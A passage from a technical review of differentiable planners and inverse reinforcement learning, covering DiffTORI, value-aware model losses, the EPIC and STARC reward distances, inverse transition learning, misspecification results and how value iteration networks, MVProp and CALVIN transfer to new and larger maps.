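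DiffTORI outscored TD-MPC and other leading methods on 14 of 15 simulated control tasks with images as input, such as making a cheetah run or swinging a ball into a cup. Keeping the new planner but removing the gradient through it lowered the results to about the level of TD-MPC, so the gradient was responsible for the improvement. However, DiffTORI is slower. Planning and differentiating took 0.052 seconds per action, compared with 0.0092 seconds for TD-MPC's planner, and on some tasks TD-MPC learned more in the same training time.

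DiffTORI's loss combines a task-performance term with three prediction errors, although its abstract describes the dynamics model as "learned to directly maximize task performance". In tests on four tasks, DiffTORI failed completely without the reward term and did worse without the term for predicting the next hidden state.

In Wan and colleagues' imitation experiments, no reward is available. The planner maximises a learned function of hidden states and actions, and training adjusts this function and the transition model until the planned actions match an expert's. On 22 simulated robot-arm tasks with ten demonstrations each, DiffTORI succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the policy that supplied its starting actions. The learned function only needs to have a maximum near the expert's action, and Wan and colleagues caution that it is "not necessarily a 'reward'" of the kind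 that inverse reinforcement learning recovers.

The DiffTORI paper also compares its method with Amos and colleagues' differentiable MPC on the pendulum task. When the pendulum had no friction, differentiable MPC did better, with a cost of 13.6 against 14.6, because its equations were correct and it had only ten parameters to learn. When friction was added, those equations left it out, and differentiable MPC's cost was 14.9 against 10.6 for DiffTORI, which was close to the expert's 10.1. A flexible network is therefore safer when nobody knows the right equations, but its parameters have no physical meaning.

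### Adding a prediction loss

A common compromise is to train on the task and add a penalty for mispredicting the next state. The penalty can apply to the next observation, such as a video frame, or to the next hidden state, as in DiffTORI. A model that predicts hidden states doesn't have to use capacity to predict every pixel.

The added loss can help early in training. If rewards are rare and the value estimates are still wrong, a model learns little from matching those values, but it can learn from real next states from the start. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* on simulated humanoids and dogs, among the hardest standard control tasks. Training on values alone was stable, but the humanoids achieved almost nothing until the researchers added a loss for predicting the next hidden state.

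In games, the benefit is much less clear. Hamrick and colleagues found that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate but didn't change its behaviour much. Guei and colleagues tried eight combinations of observation and hidden-state losses in Go and eight in Breakout, and found no clear trend in playing strength. In Breakout, adding the hidden-state loss raised the score in three of four comparisons, each time by less than 10%. It also made the decoded pictures much clearer, so the extra loss can improve a model's predictions without improving its play.

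Voelcker and colleagues also found a flaw in the value loss itself, which affects models that predict random outcomes. Suppose the courier's ferry really does go to the town worth 10 or the town worth 0, with equal probability. Training compares the value of one outcome sampled from the model with the value of one real outcome. If the model is exactly right, the two values differ by 10 half the time, so the average squared difference is 50. A model that always predicts the town worth 5 is wrong by 5 every time, for an average of 25. The wrong model has half the loss of the right one. In general, the expected loss is

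$$\big(\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V]-\mathbb E_P[V]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\tilde P}(V)+\mathrm{Var}_P(V),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance. The middle term penalises the model for being random, even when the world is. Voelcker and colleagues' solution is to draw at least two samples from the model, estimate this variance and subtract it. Both ferry models then have a loss of 25, as they should, since they are value equivalent.

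MuZero-style training can also distort the value estimates. The loss compares the value of the town in the model's sample with the outcome of a separate real trip, so it pulls the estimates for both towns towards their average of 5, and the courier could no longer tell which town is better. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the values with an ordinary loss on real states. Correcting for the variance clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks.

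A deterministic model avoids the variance problem, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can predict the right values even in a random environment. But a prediction loss may conflict with the value loss. A deterministic model with the lowest squared prediction error predicts the average of the possible next hidden states, and that average has the right value only if value is a linear function of the hidden state (plus a constant). For example, if the point halfway between the two towns' hidden states has a value of 8, the prediction loss favours a model that overvalues the ferry.

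### What such a model can be trusted for

A model trained this way is most reliable for choosing between familiar actions with the same reward and planner as in training. Even searching more than in training can make performance worse. Guei and colleagues trained their Atari agents with 18 simulated sequences per move. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell when the search used thousands, probably because errors built up deeper in the tree. More search kept helping in Go and Gomoku, where the model was more accurate.

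Changing where a planner starts can hurt performance even more. In DiffTORI's imitation experiments, the planner normally started with an action from a separate policy and then improved it. On a tool-hanging task, it failed 8% of the time with this starting point and every time with a random one. Wan and colleagues suggest that the planner got stuck at poor local solutions. The learned function helped the planner improve a good action but couldn't guide it to one from a random start.

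Good performance doesn't show that the model predicts accurately. An engineer might want to use a robot's planning model to warn people nearby where the robot will go, or to check a proposed plan for collisions. Training on returns alone doesn't ensure that the model can do either, because the model may leave out a person whose position has never affected the reward. For these uses, the engineer needs to train the model on real next states and measure its prediction errors, including for plans the robot wouldn't normally choose.

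The learned reward is equally unreliable as evidence of what a demonstrator wants, and so is the learned transition model as evidence of what they believe. A value iteration network can imitate someone perfectly even if its transition model lets people walk through walls.

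## Testing a learned model before relying on it

The usual check on a fitted planner is to hold back some demonstrations and count how many of their actions it predicts. This catches a planner that has memorised its training data. But the held-back demonstrations come from the same environment as the training demonstrations, where many wrong models predict the same actions as the right one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three reachable states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to rank C above B. It still goes to A every time, so its predictions look perfect. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

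Accuracy on altered maps is a harder test, but one of Shah and colleagues' planners passed it even though its reward was useless. The five tests below check for more specific faults, starting with the easiest to run, refitting, which takes only computing time. The last test requires new behaviour from the demonstrator.

### Refit from several starting points

An analyst can fit the same model to the same data from, say, 20 random starting points, then compare the losses and the parameters. If the losses differ, some runs got stuck, as half did when Amos and colleagues fitted linear dynamics through a controller. If the losses are equal but the parameters differ, the data don't determine the parameters.

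The test should measure how much the equally good fits disagree about the decision at hand. In the earlier choice between a safe payment and a risky prize, one starting point led to a believed 0.664 chance of winning a prize worth 3.01, and another led to a 0.399 chance of winning one worth 5.01. Both fits predict 73.1% risky choices. If failure carries a penalty of 3, they predict 50% and 31%, while the demonstrator's true rate is 38%. This gap between the predictions is a warning, but it isn't a confidence interval, because other starting points could make it wider or narrower.

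Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. If every run is based on the false assumption that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics, they can all converge on the same wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest also comparing rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be correct. This helps only if the methods don't share a mistake.

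### Compare predicted next states with real ones

If a transition model is supposed to match the true dynamics, the analyst can compare its predictions with recorded next states. The analyst should measure the error separately for actions and places that the demonstrations covered and for those they didn't, because a model can be very accurate along the demonstrator's usual route and little better than a guess elsewhere. Testing on randomly held-out steps won't reveal this, because those steps come from the same route. The analyst has to hold out whole regions or actions, or collect new data.

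*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in the records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Clinicians never gave intravenous fluids to patients in one particular condition, so a model based on counting outcomes makes every next state equally likely. Herman and colleagues' method put all the probability on a single next state. The records cannot be used to check that prediction, but such certainty about a treatment never tried in that condition is a sign of a fault.

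The direction of the errors can also help identify their cause. Errors that point towards the goal suggest that the model fits the demonstrator's choices by treating the demonstrator as too optimistic, as happened on Wei and colleagues' grid. Errors in random directions are more likely to come from a lack of data.

When the aim is to recover a person's beliefs, the fitted model should be compared with what the person expects to happen, rather than with real transitions. An analyst could pause Lunar Lander, ask the player where the craft will be in two seconds with the engine off, and compare the answer with the fitted model's prediction. A mismatch doesn't prove the fitted model wrong, because people may plan with a simpler model than the one they describe. But if the player's answers match the real gravity and the fitted gravity is far too low, slow reactions become a more likely explanation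 for late braking.

A model trained only for value equivalence can fail this test and still choose good actions.

### Measure the distance between rewards

A useful distance between two reward functions first removes harmless differences, such as positive scaling and potential-based shaping. Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor comparison. Multiplying a reward by 100 produces a large difference but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The difference between a tiny reward and its negative is small, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

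Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. The expectation cancels any shaping. The distance is then

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

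where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.

STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STARC*. These distances also use the transition model. One version standardises a reward by computing

$$c(R)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

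for a fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing at random. This is how much better action $a$ is than following $\pi$. The distance is

$$d_{\text{STARC}}(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert_2.$$

Both distances range from 0 to 1. For example, if a person chooses among three options worth 2, 1 and 0, and the learned values are 2, 0 and 1, both distances are 0.5.

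#### The cold room again

In the earlier example, a person in a cold room had a reward of −1 for each step of waiting and −2 for leaving. An analyst who assumed that waiting had a reward of 0 matched the behaviour by giving leaving a reward of +8. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy that picks each action half the time, the standardised rewards are:

| Door | Reward | Wait | Try to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
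| Working | True | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Working | Fitted | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Jammed | True | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jammed | Fitted | −4 | 4 |

The STARC distance is 0 while the door works. Once the door jams, the distance is 1, the maximum, because the fitted reward now ranks the two actions in the wrong order. An analyst should therefore compute STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, as Skalse and colleagues recommend.

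EPIC doesn't use the transition model, so it gives the same distance whether the door works or is jammed. If all transitions count equally, including impossible ones such as waiting and ending up outside, that distance is 0.97. Such a high value is a false alarm while the door works, but it correctly indicates a problem once the door jams.

The analyst could have avoided the problem by making the reward depend on the outcome as well as the action. Suppose the analyst adds 1 to the true reward for any step that ends in the cold room and 10 for any step from the room that ends outside. The rewards for waiting and leaving are still 0 and 8, but the reward for a failed attempt to leave is −1. With this reward, the analyst would correctly predict that the person tries to leave 26.9% of the time when the door is jammed.

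#### What each distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if one agent optimises $R_2$ when $R_1$ is the true reward, its regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds even for untested dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur under them. But it is very loose. With 25 states, four actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can reach 2,500, so at $\gamma=0.9$ and with a reward of norm 1, the bound can be as much as 400,000 times the distance.

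STARC's guarantee covers one environment but is stronger there. If an agent moves from any policy to another that is at least as good under $R_2$, its loss under $R_1$, divided by the range of returns possible under $R_1$, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some apparent improvement under $R_2$ would cause a large loss under $R_1$. EPIC has no lower bound, as the working door illustrates. The constants in STARC's bounds depend on the environment, so the distance alone doesn't give a safety margin either.

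Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90 on a scale with a maximum of 2. It should have been 0, but sampling noise always adds to the estimate. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, so they may be useful for comparing rewards even when the distances themselves are wrong.

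EPIC depends heavily on the choice of coverage distribution when a reward is wrong in rarely visited places. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that was correct everywhere except near one state, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on random ones, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, so demonstrations alone are poor coverage. Very broad coverage can also be a problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward far outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

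### Plan with the learned reward and the true dynamics

The next test runs an exact planner on the learned reward and the true dynamics, then measures how much true reward the resulting policy collects. This detects a learned reward that works only with the planner it was trained with, in which case the original planner imitates well but the exact planner gets a low return.

Gleave and colleagues saw this in a maze where a simulated agent had to go around a wall. They tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. The policy from that training performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, but a new policy trained from scratch on the learned reward did far worse. In the table below, returns closer to zero are better, and the EPIC distances use random coverage.

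| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | n/a | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences between routes | 0.07 | n/a | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, depends on state | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, depends on state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | n/a | −30.4 | −29.1 |

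These new policies came from reinforcement learning, which adds its own errors. After the wall moved, training on the reward learned from preferences led to a higher return than training on the true reward, so training on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum. An exact planner removes this uncertainty. Where exact planning is impossible, also training a policy on the true reward shows how much of a poor result comes from the training rather than the learned reward.

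The test requires a true reward to score against. With human demonstrators, an experimenter can supply one by paying them for points in a game. Even then, a high return only shows that the learned reward leads to good behaviour in that environment. In the three-state example, the agent would pass as long as it could reach A.

### Change one thing and predict the result

In the last test, the analyst changes one feature of the task, such as a wall, a goal or the penalty for failure, and writes down the predicted change in behaviour before observing the demonstrator again. Changing only one feature makes it easier to find the cause of a wrong prediction.

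The change has to affect a trade-off that the original task did not settle. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a three-by-three grid. The optimal path is the same for both when the floor is dry and the agent's moves always succeed. One of them has a "cliff" with a reward of −4 beside that path. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for that reward takes a route further from the edge, despite a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but no test on a dry floor could distinguish their optimal policies, and moving a wall might not help either.

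The penalty of 3 for failure in the risky choice does separate the competing explanations. A demonstrator who expects to win half the time would take the risk in about 8 of 20 choices, while one who is certain of winning would take it in about 15. The demonstrator must know about the change, or the test will measure how quickly they notice it.

### A posterior that predicts transfer

Benac and colleagues' Inverse Transition Learning method estimates the true dynamics from an expert's demonstrations when the reward is known. Like Herman and colleagues' method, it uses the expert's avoidance of some actions as evidence about the outcomes of those actions.

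The method assumes that the expert is nearly optimal. In each visited state, any two actions $a$ and $b$ that the expert took must have similar Q-values, and any action $c$ that the expert never took must be clearly worse:

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)|\le\varepsilon,\qquad Q(s,a)-Q(s,c)\ge\varepsilon.$$

The program looks for the transition model that satisfies these constraints while staying as close as possible to the observed frequencies. The constraints aren't linear in the transition probabilities because Q-values depend on the whole plan. The program therefore uses the previous round's values for later states, solves the resulting simpler problem, and repeats until every constraint holds.

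The Bayesian version draws many plausible transition models from a standard count-based posterior, restricted to models that satisfy the constraints. Random draws from the unrestricted posterior almost never satisfy them, so the method uses a sampler that moves through the space of models and reflects off the constraint boundaries. This reduces the share of rejected samples to between 20% and 60%.

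To predict whether the models will transfer to a new reward, the analyst finds the best policy for each sampled model under that reward. Bayesian regret is the average difference in value between two such policies:

$$\mathbb E_{T,T'}\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\Big|V^{\pi^*(T)}(s_0;T)-V^{\pi^*(T')}(s_0;T)\Big|.$$

Here $T$ and $T'$ are two sampled transition models, $\pi^*(T)$ is the best policy for $T$, and the values are computed under $T$. If the regret is low, the remaining uncertainty about the dynamics hardly affects which policy is best. Calculating the regret requires no new demonstrations.

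Benac and colleagues tested the method on a 25-square grid with slippery moves, ten random worlds with 15 states each, and records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions, which they simplified to 36 states and four treatment options. To create the new rewards, they moved a row of penalty squares on the grid, reversed the ranking of states in the random worlds, and left oxygen levels out of the intensive-care reward. The table gives the share of states in which the resulting policy chose a near-optimal action.

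| Task | Counting outcomes | Herman and colleagues | Inverse Transition Learning | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, original reward | 37% | 65% | 65% | 78% |
| Grid, new reward | 39% | 50% | 51% | 64% |
| Random worlds, original reward | 43% | 54% | 76% | 75% |
| Random worlds, new reward | 46% | 46% | 50% | 38% |
| Intensive care, original reward | 52% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Intensive care, new reward | 58% | 68% | 97% | 90% |

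The constraints force the model to rate the actions that clinicians took above others, so the perfect scores in intensive care are weaker evidence than they look. On the new rewards, which are a better test, the basic method did at least as well as the alternatives, but in the random worlds the Bayesian version did worse than simple counting. Reversing the ranking sends the agent to states that the expert avoided, where there is little data.

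Bayesian regret predicted returns well in the grid and random worlds, where higher regret went with lower returns. The intensive-care results are mixed. With $\varepsilon=5$, regret rose from 2.49 to 2.80 under the new reward as the share of near-optimal actions fell. With $\varepsilon=10$, regret fell from 0.55 to 0.44 even though that share fell from 100% to 94%. The new reward has a narrower range, which tends to lower regret, so an analyst should rescale regrets before comparing them across rewards.

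The Bayesian version is also slow, taking about four hours on each grid dataset compared with a third of a second for the basic method. Both versions assume that the expert knows the true dynamics, so they can't recover an expert's mistaken beliefs about them. An extension that also learned the reward did almost as well on the grid, but its initial reward estimate already included the goal.

### When the assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong

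Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires assuming a rule by which the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a framework for studying cases where the demonstrator follows a different rule. They ask whether, given unlimited data, the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or to rank all policies in the same order.

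Assuming the wrong temperature can be harmless. Skalse and Abate note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it only rescales the reward. But the ranking can change if the analyst fixes part of the reward. In the risky choice, the safe payment is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 2. An analyst who fixes the value of the safe payment at 1 but assumes a temperature of 2 instead of 1 will estimate that the gamble is worth 3, and will wrongly predict that the demonstrator prefers it to a safe payment of 2.5.

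Errors in the discount factor or transition model are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error can, for some rewards, put the inferred reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. The result holds for soft planners, optimal planners, and most other sensible models of behaviour.

Suppose two ferries each reach a town worth 100 half the time and a town worth 0 otherwise. The demonstrator gets an extra reward of 1 for taking the more comfortable red ferry. The analyst knows what the towns are worth but thinks the red ferry reaches the good town 52% of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, that error adds $0.9\times0.02\times100=1.8$ to the red ferry's estimated value, so its fitted reward is $1-1.8=-0.8$. The fit reproduces the demonstrator's choices perfectly but gets the sign of the preference wrong. If the good town were worth 1,000, an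 error of 0.2 percentage points would produce the same result. A wrong discount factor has a similar effect, because it changes the weight on each action's future value.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. A demonstrator with a very weak preference chooses almost at random, so a few unusual choices can reverse the inferred preference.

These worst-case results allow the reward to take any form. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could help, as long as the true reward is still among them. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), finds that the ambiguity described earlier is harmless where the reward was learned but can prevent transfer, under all the standard models. An analyst can check how serious the problem is in a particular case by refitting with several plausible discount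 factors and transition models. If the conclusion changes between fits, the data alone don't support it.

Another option is to assume less about how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. They keep every reward consistent with all the limits, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. They also construct cases where a method that assumes a particular kind of random error keeps a constant error, while theirs comes arbitrarily close to the right answer. However, a limit that is too strict can exclude the correct reward. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the analyst needs another rule for choosing from the set. The method also assumes a known transition model, so it doesn't protect against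 the error in the ferry example.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting points give different losses | Local minima | Keep the best runs, or start from dynamics estimated from recorded outcomes |
| Equal losses but different parameters | The data don't determine the parameters | Add tasks with known rewards or different dynamics |
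| Near-certain predictions about untried actions | Too little data there | Collect data on those actions, or keep a posterior |
| Predicted moves err towards the goal | The fit explains choices through optimism | Give recorded outcomes more weight if the demonstrator knows the dynamics |
| Fitted beliefs contradict the demonstrator's stated expectations | Slow reactions, a simplified mental model or a wrong reward | Test the demonstrator's predictions and reactions separately |
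| EPIC distance depends heavily on coverage | The reward is wrong in rarely visited places | Mix expert and random behaviour in the coverage |
| STARC distance is near 0 in the old environment and large in the new one | The reward credits an action for its usual outcome | Make the reward depend on outcomes, and fit it in several environments |
| Good imitation, but a low return with an exact planner | The reward and its original planner adapted to each other | Fix the planner first, using known rewards or a near-optimal start |
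| Wrong prediction when the cost of failure changes | The fit confuses beliefs with preferences | Vary a known prize or penalty, then refit |
| A small change in the discount factor reverses a preference | The conclusion depends on an assumption | Restrict the reward, or report the range of answers |

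## Transfer to new maps and new goals

When only the walls or the goal change, actions still move the agent by the same rule, so a planner that has learned the rule should need no further training. Researchers usually test this by giving a trained planner maps that were not in its training data and counting how often it reaches the goal.

Most of these tests reuse the whole planner, so a high success rate shows that the reward and the transition model work together on the new map, but not that either would work alone. On Shah and colleagues' altered grids, the planner that predicted behaviour best had a useless reward.

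### New maps of a familiar kind

For each of three map sizes, Tamar and colleagues trained a value iteration network on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest routes on each. They then tested each network on new maps without retraining. The reward network turned the picture of each new map into a reward map, and the planner used the kernels and final layer learned in training. For comparison, they trained two networks that chose an action directly from the picture, without planning. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was a "fully convolutional" network whose first layer takes in the whole map at once.

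| Map size | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 by 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 by 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

Planning made little difference on the smallest maps, but on the largest ones the convolutional network failed more than eight times as often as the planner.

Counting correctly predicted actions would not have shown this. On 28-by-28 maps, the value iteration network disagreed with the demonstrated action 11% of the time, and the fully convolutional network only 9%. A different action does no harm where two routes are equally short, but at the entrance to a dead end it can make the whole attempt fail. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the value iteration network makes its errors on less important parts of the route.

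The planner's advantage doesn't depend on demonstrations. When both kinds of network learned by trial and error, the planner reached the goal on 82.5% of new 16-by-16 maps, compared with 33.1% for the convolutional network, even though the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

In the experiment with a particle that has mass and inertia, the planner's average final distance to the goal rose from 0.30 on the training layouts to 0.35 on 40 new ones, while the convolutional network's rose from 0.39 to 0.59. Most of the planner's advantage on the new layouts therefore came from this smaller increase.

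The new maps in all these experiments came from the same random generator as the training maps, with the same size and the same kind of scattered obstacles. The results are good evidence that the planner works on new arrangements of these obstacles, but they don't show whether it works on other kinds of maps.

The Mars experiment has a similar limit. The value iteration network had an 84.8% success rate on 1,000 held-out image patches, not far below the 90.3% of a planner with a trained obstacle classifier. But those patches and the 10,000 training patches all came from one area of 33.3 by 6.3 kilometres, which has room for only about 1,200 non-overlapping patches at the stated resolution. Unless the test patches came from a separate part of the area, much of the test terrain was also in the training images.

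The web-page search differed from training in one way. Both networks had trained only on searches that began at the front page, but they were also tested on searches from random pages. From the front page, the planner succeeded only five more times than the other network in 2,000 new searches. From random pages, it succeeded 346 times to the other network's 304. Tamar and colleagues call this lead significant, but it is only about 1.7 standard errors if the outcomes are independent, just short of the usual threshold of 2. We also learn little about learned transition models from this experiment, because the researchers fixed the planner's transitions to match the links between categories and trained only the rest.

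A preliminary test on the full Wikipedia, with 4.8 million pages, gave mixed results. The planner's first choice of link was wrong 50.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% without planning. But the correct link was missing from the top four choices slightly more often with planning (26.1%) than without it (24.4%).

Transfer also depends on the number of training maps. *Value Iteration Networks* used 5,000 for each map size. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) trained the same kind of planner on between 5 and 40 mazes, with 1 or 16 demonstrations in each, and found that it did not generalise to 10 new mazes. The paper attributes this to the mazes' winding tunnels, which it says require far more training data than it supplied. Many combinations of rewards and kernels could fit a few training maps, and most of them would fail on other maps.

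Some researchers now test world models trained on similarly few layouts. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) uses 1,000 training trajectories from five mazes and evaluates planning in other mazes. The agent moves at random in those trajectories, so they show how movement works but not how an expert would choose actions.

### Larger maps

A value iteration network uses the same kernels in every pass, so an engineer can run it on a larger map by adding passes, without retraining it. The network should work on the larger map if it has learned a general rule for planning.

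Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) found in *Value Propagation Networks* that transfer often fails. They trained planners by trial and error, starting with short routes and gradually allowing longer ones, and ended an episode whenever the agent hit a wall. The table gives the success rates of a value iteration network and two planners they designed, VProp and MVProp. The 16-by-16 maps are Tamar and colleagues' test maps.

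| Map size | Value iteration network | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32 by 32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64 by 64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

The value iteration network already did poorly on the smallest maps, so its failures on larger maps partly reflect poor training. VProp's results are more informative about transfer, because it did well on the smallest maps and then dropped by over 40 percentage points on larger ones.

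Nardelli and colleagues trace this problem to the use of negative rewards for walls. Suppose a network has learned a reward of −0.01 for each open square and −0.3 for a wall square, with almost no discounting. Walking through a wall one square thick then costs 0.29 more than crossing an open square, so the planner will go around only if the detour adds fewer than 29 moves. On small training maps, where no detour is that long, the planner always chooses correctly. On a larger map with a detour of 40 moves, it heads into the wall. (An earlier calculation found that a penalty of 0.9 was enough on any map, but it assumed that moves were free and $\gamma$ was 0.9.)

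The fault is in the learned reward, yet no test on maps of the original size could reveal it.

VProp can avoid the problem, but training doesn't force it to. For each square $i$, a network predicts rewards and a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much value passes through the square. A wall can have either a low $p_i$ or a large penalty, and both work equally well on small maps. MVProp removes the second option. Its update is

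$$v_i\leftarrow\max\Big(v_i,\;\max_{j}\big[(1-p_i)\,r_i+p_i\,v_j\big]\Big),$$

where $j$ ranges over the neighbouring squares and the reward $r_i$ can't be negative. The only way to represent a wall is to set $p_i$ close to 0, so that almost no value from the other side gets through. This works for a detour of any length.

MVProp's perfect scores depend on a built-in assumption that each action always leads to one particular neighbouring square, which leaves it much less to learn about transitions than a value iteration network. In a separate experiment with less predictable surroundings, Nardelli and colleagues trained MVProp on 8-by-8 maps with moving obstacles and enemies, and it still generalised to 32-by-32 maps much better than the value iteration network.

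Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with planners that had learned from demonstrations. They trained the planners on 15-by-15 maps, then tested them on 1,000 new maps at each of six sizes up to 99 by 99. Every planner's success rate fell as the maps grew. The value iteration network generalised poorly when trained with either unrolling or implicit differentiation, and a version with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry did much better. The gated planner did better with unrolling than with implicit differentiation. Overall, planners generalised about equally well with either method. This is expected, because the methods affect training, and the difficulty here lies in running the trained planner.

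Some of this decline may come from running too few planning passes. Zhao and colleagues kept the number of passes the same as in training, at 50 for unrolled planners and 80 for implicit ones. If each pass carries information one square, 80 passes can't connect opposite corners of a 99-by-99 map, even without walls. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of a bad learned rule from the effect of stopping too early.

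### Moving walls into the transition model

Ishida and Henriques (2022), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, found that wall penalties can fail even when the map size stays the same. They trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes, and in 24.6% of states it scored at least one move into a wall at least as high as a possible move. Its value map also contained false peaks, which are squares with higher values than all their neighbours even though the goal is elsewhere, and agents that reached one stopped moving.

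Their own planner, CALVIN, splits the transition model into two parts. The first, $\hat P(s'-s|a)$, gives the movement that an action normally produces and is the same everywhere on the map. The second, $\hat A(s,a)$, is a prediction between 0 and 1 of whether the action is possible in that state. For every action except stopping, the Q-value is

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat A(s,a)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'-s|a)\,V(s').$$

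When $\hat A(s,a)$ is 0, the value on the other side of a wall doesn't affect the Q-value, and the action earns only a learned reward for failure. CALVIN also has a "done" action, which the agent must choose at the target to succeed.

Ishida and Henriques found that the imitation loss alone did not reliably train these parts. They added a loss that compares $\hat P$ with the movements recorded in the demonstrations, and another that trains $\hat A$ to favour the demonstrated actions. The movement model therefore learns from outcomes as well as choices, as in Herman and colleagues' joint fit. With these changes, the share of states where the planner scored some impossible move at least as high as a possible one fell to 1.6%.

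They also gave more weight to training steps close to the target, because in mazes that the agent had to explore, 90% of the training examples came from before the target was in view. The table shows the planners' success rates with this weighting on new 15-by-15 mazes, without further training.

| Task | Value iteration network | Gated planner | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 77.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
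| Agent must explore | 1.7% | 11.3% | 92.2% |
| Agent must explore and turn to face its direction of travel | 15.2% | 28.5% | 93.7% |

The first row shows that Tamar and colleagues' near-perfect results depended heavily on their maps. In mazes, which have long corridors and dead ends, the same type of network failed more than a fifth of the time. In the second row, the new weighting was as important as the new planner. Without the weighting, CALVIN succeeded only 48.0% of the time.

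Ishida and Henriques then tested the planners in simulated 3D mazes, where the agent sees only what is in front of its camera. All three planners used a new component that places features from the camera images on a map. On new mazes built from an 8-by-8 grid of cells, CALVIN succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the value iteration network and 33.3% for the gated planner. Two standard reinforcement learning methods without a planner succeeded 23.6% and 14.7% of the time, even though they had an easier rule for finishing the task. On 3-by-3 mazes, one of those methods succeeded 98.7% of the time, slightly above CALVIN's 97.7%, so planning again helped mainly over longer distances.

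In the hardest test, the agent had to find a soda bottle using photographs that a real robot had taken inside buildings. In the training buildings, CALVIN succeeded 70.3% of the time and the value iteration network 61.6%. In new buildings, the rates were 47.6% and 45.0%, and CALVIN's varied by 6 points between runs. Ishida and Henriques accept that this last difference is inconclusive, partly because there were so few new buildings. CALVIN's clear advantage in simulated mazes has therefore not yet carried over to unfamiliar real rooms. All the 3D tests also assume that the agent knows its exact position and the distance to everything it sees, and that nothing else moves.

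### Reusing an explicit reward and transition model

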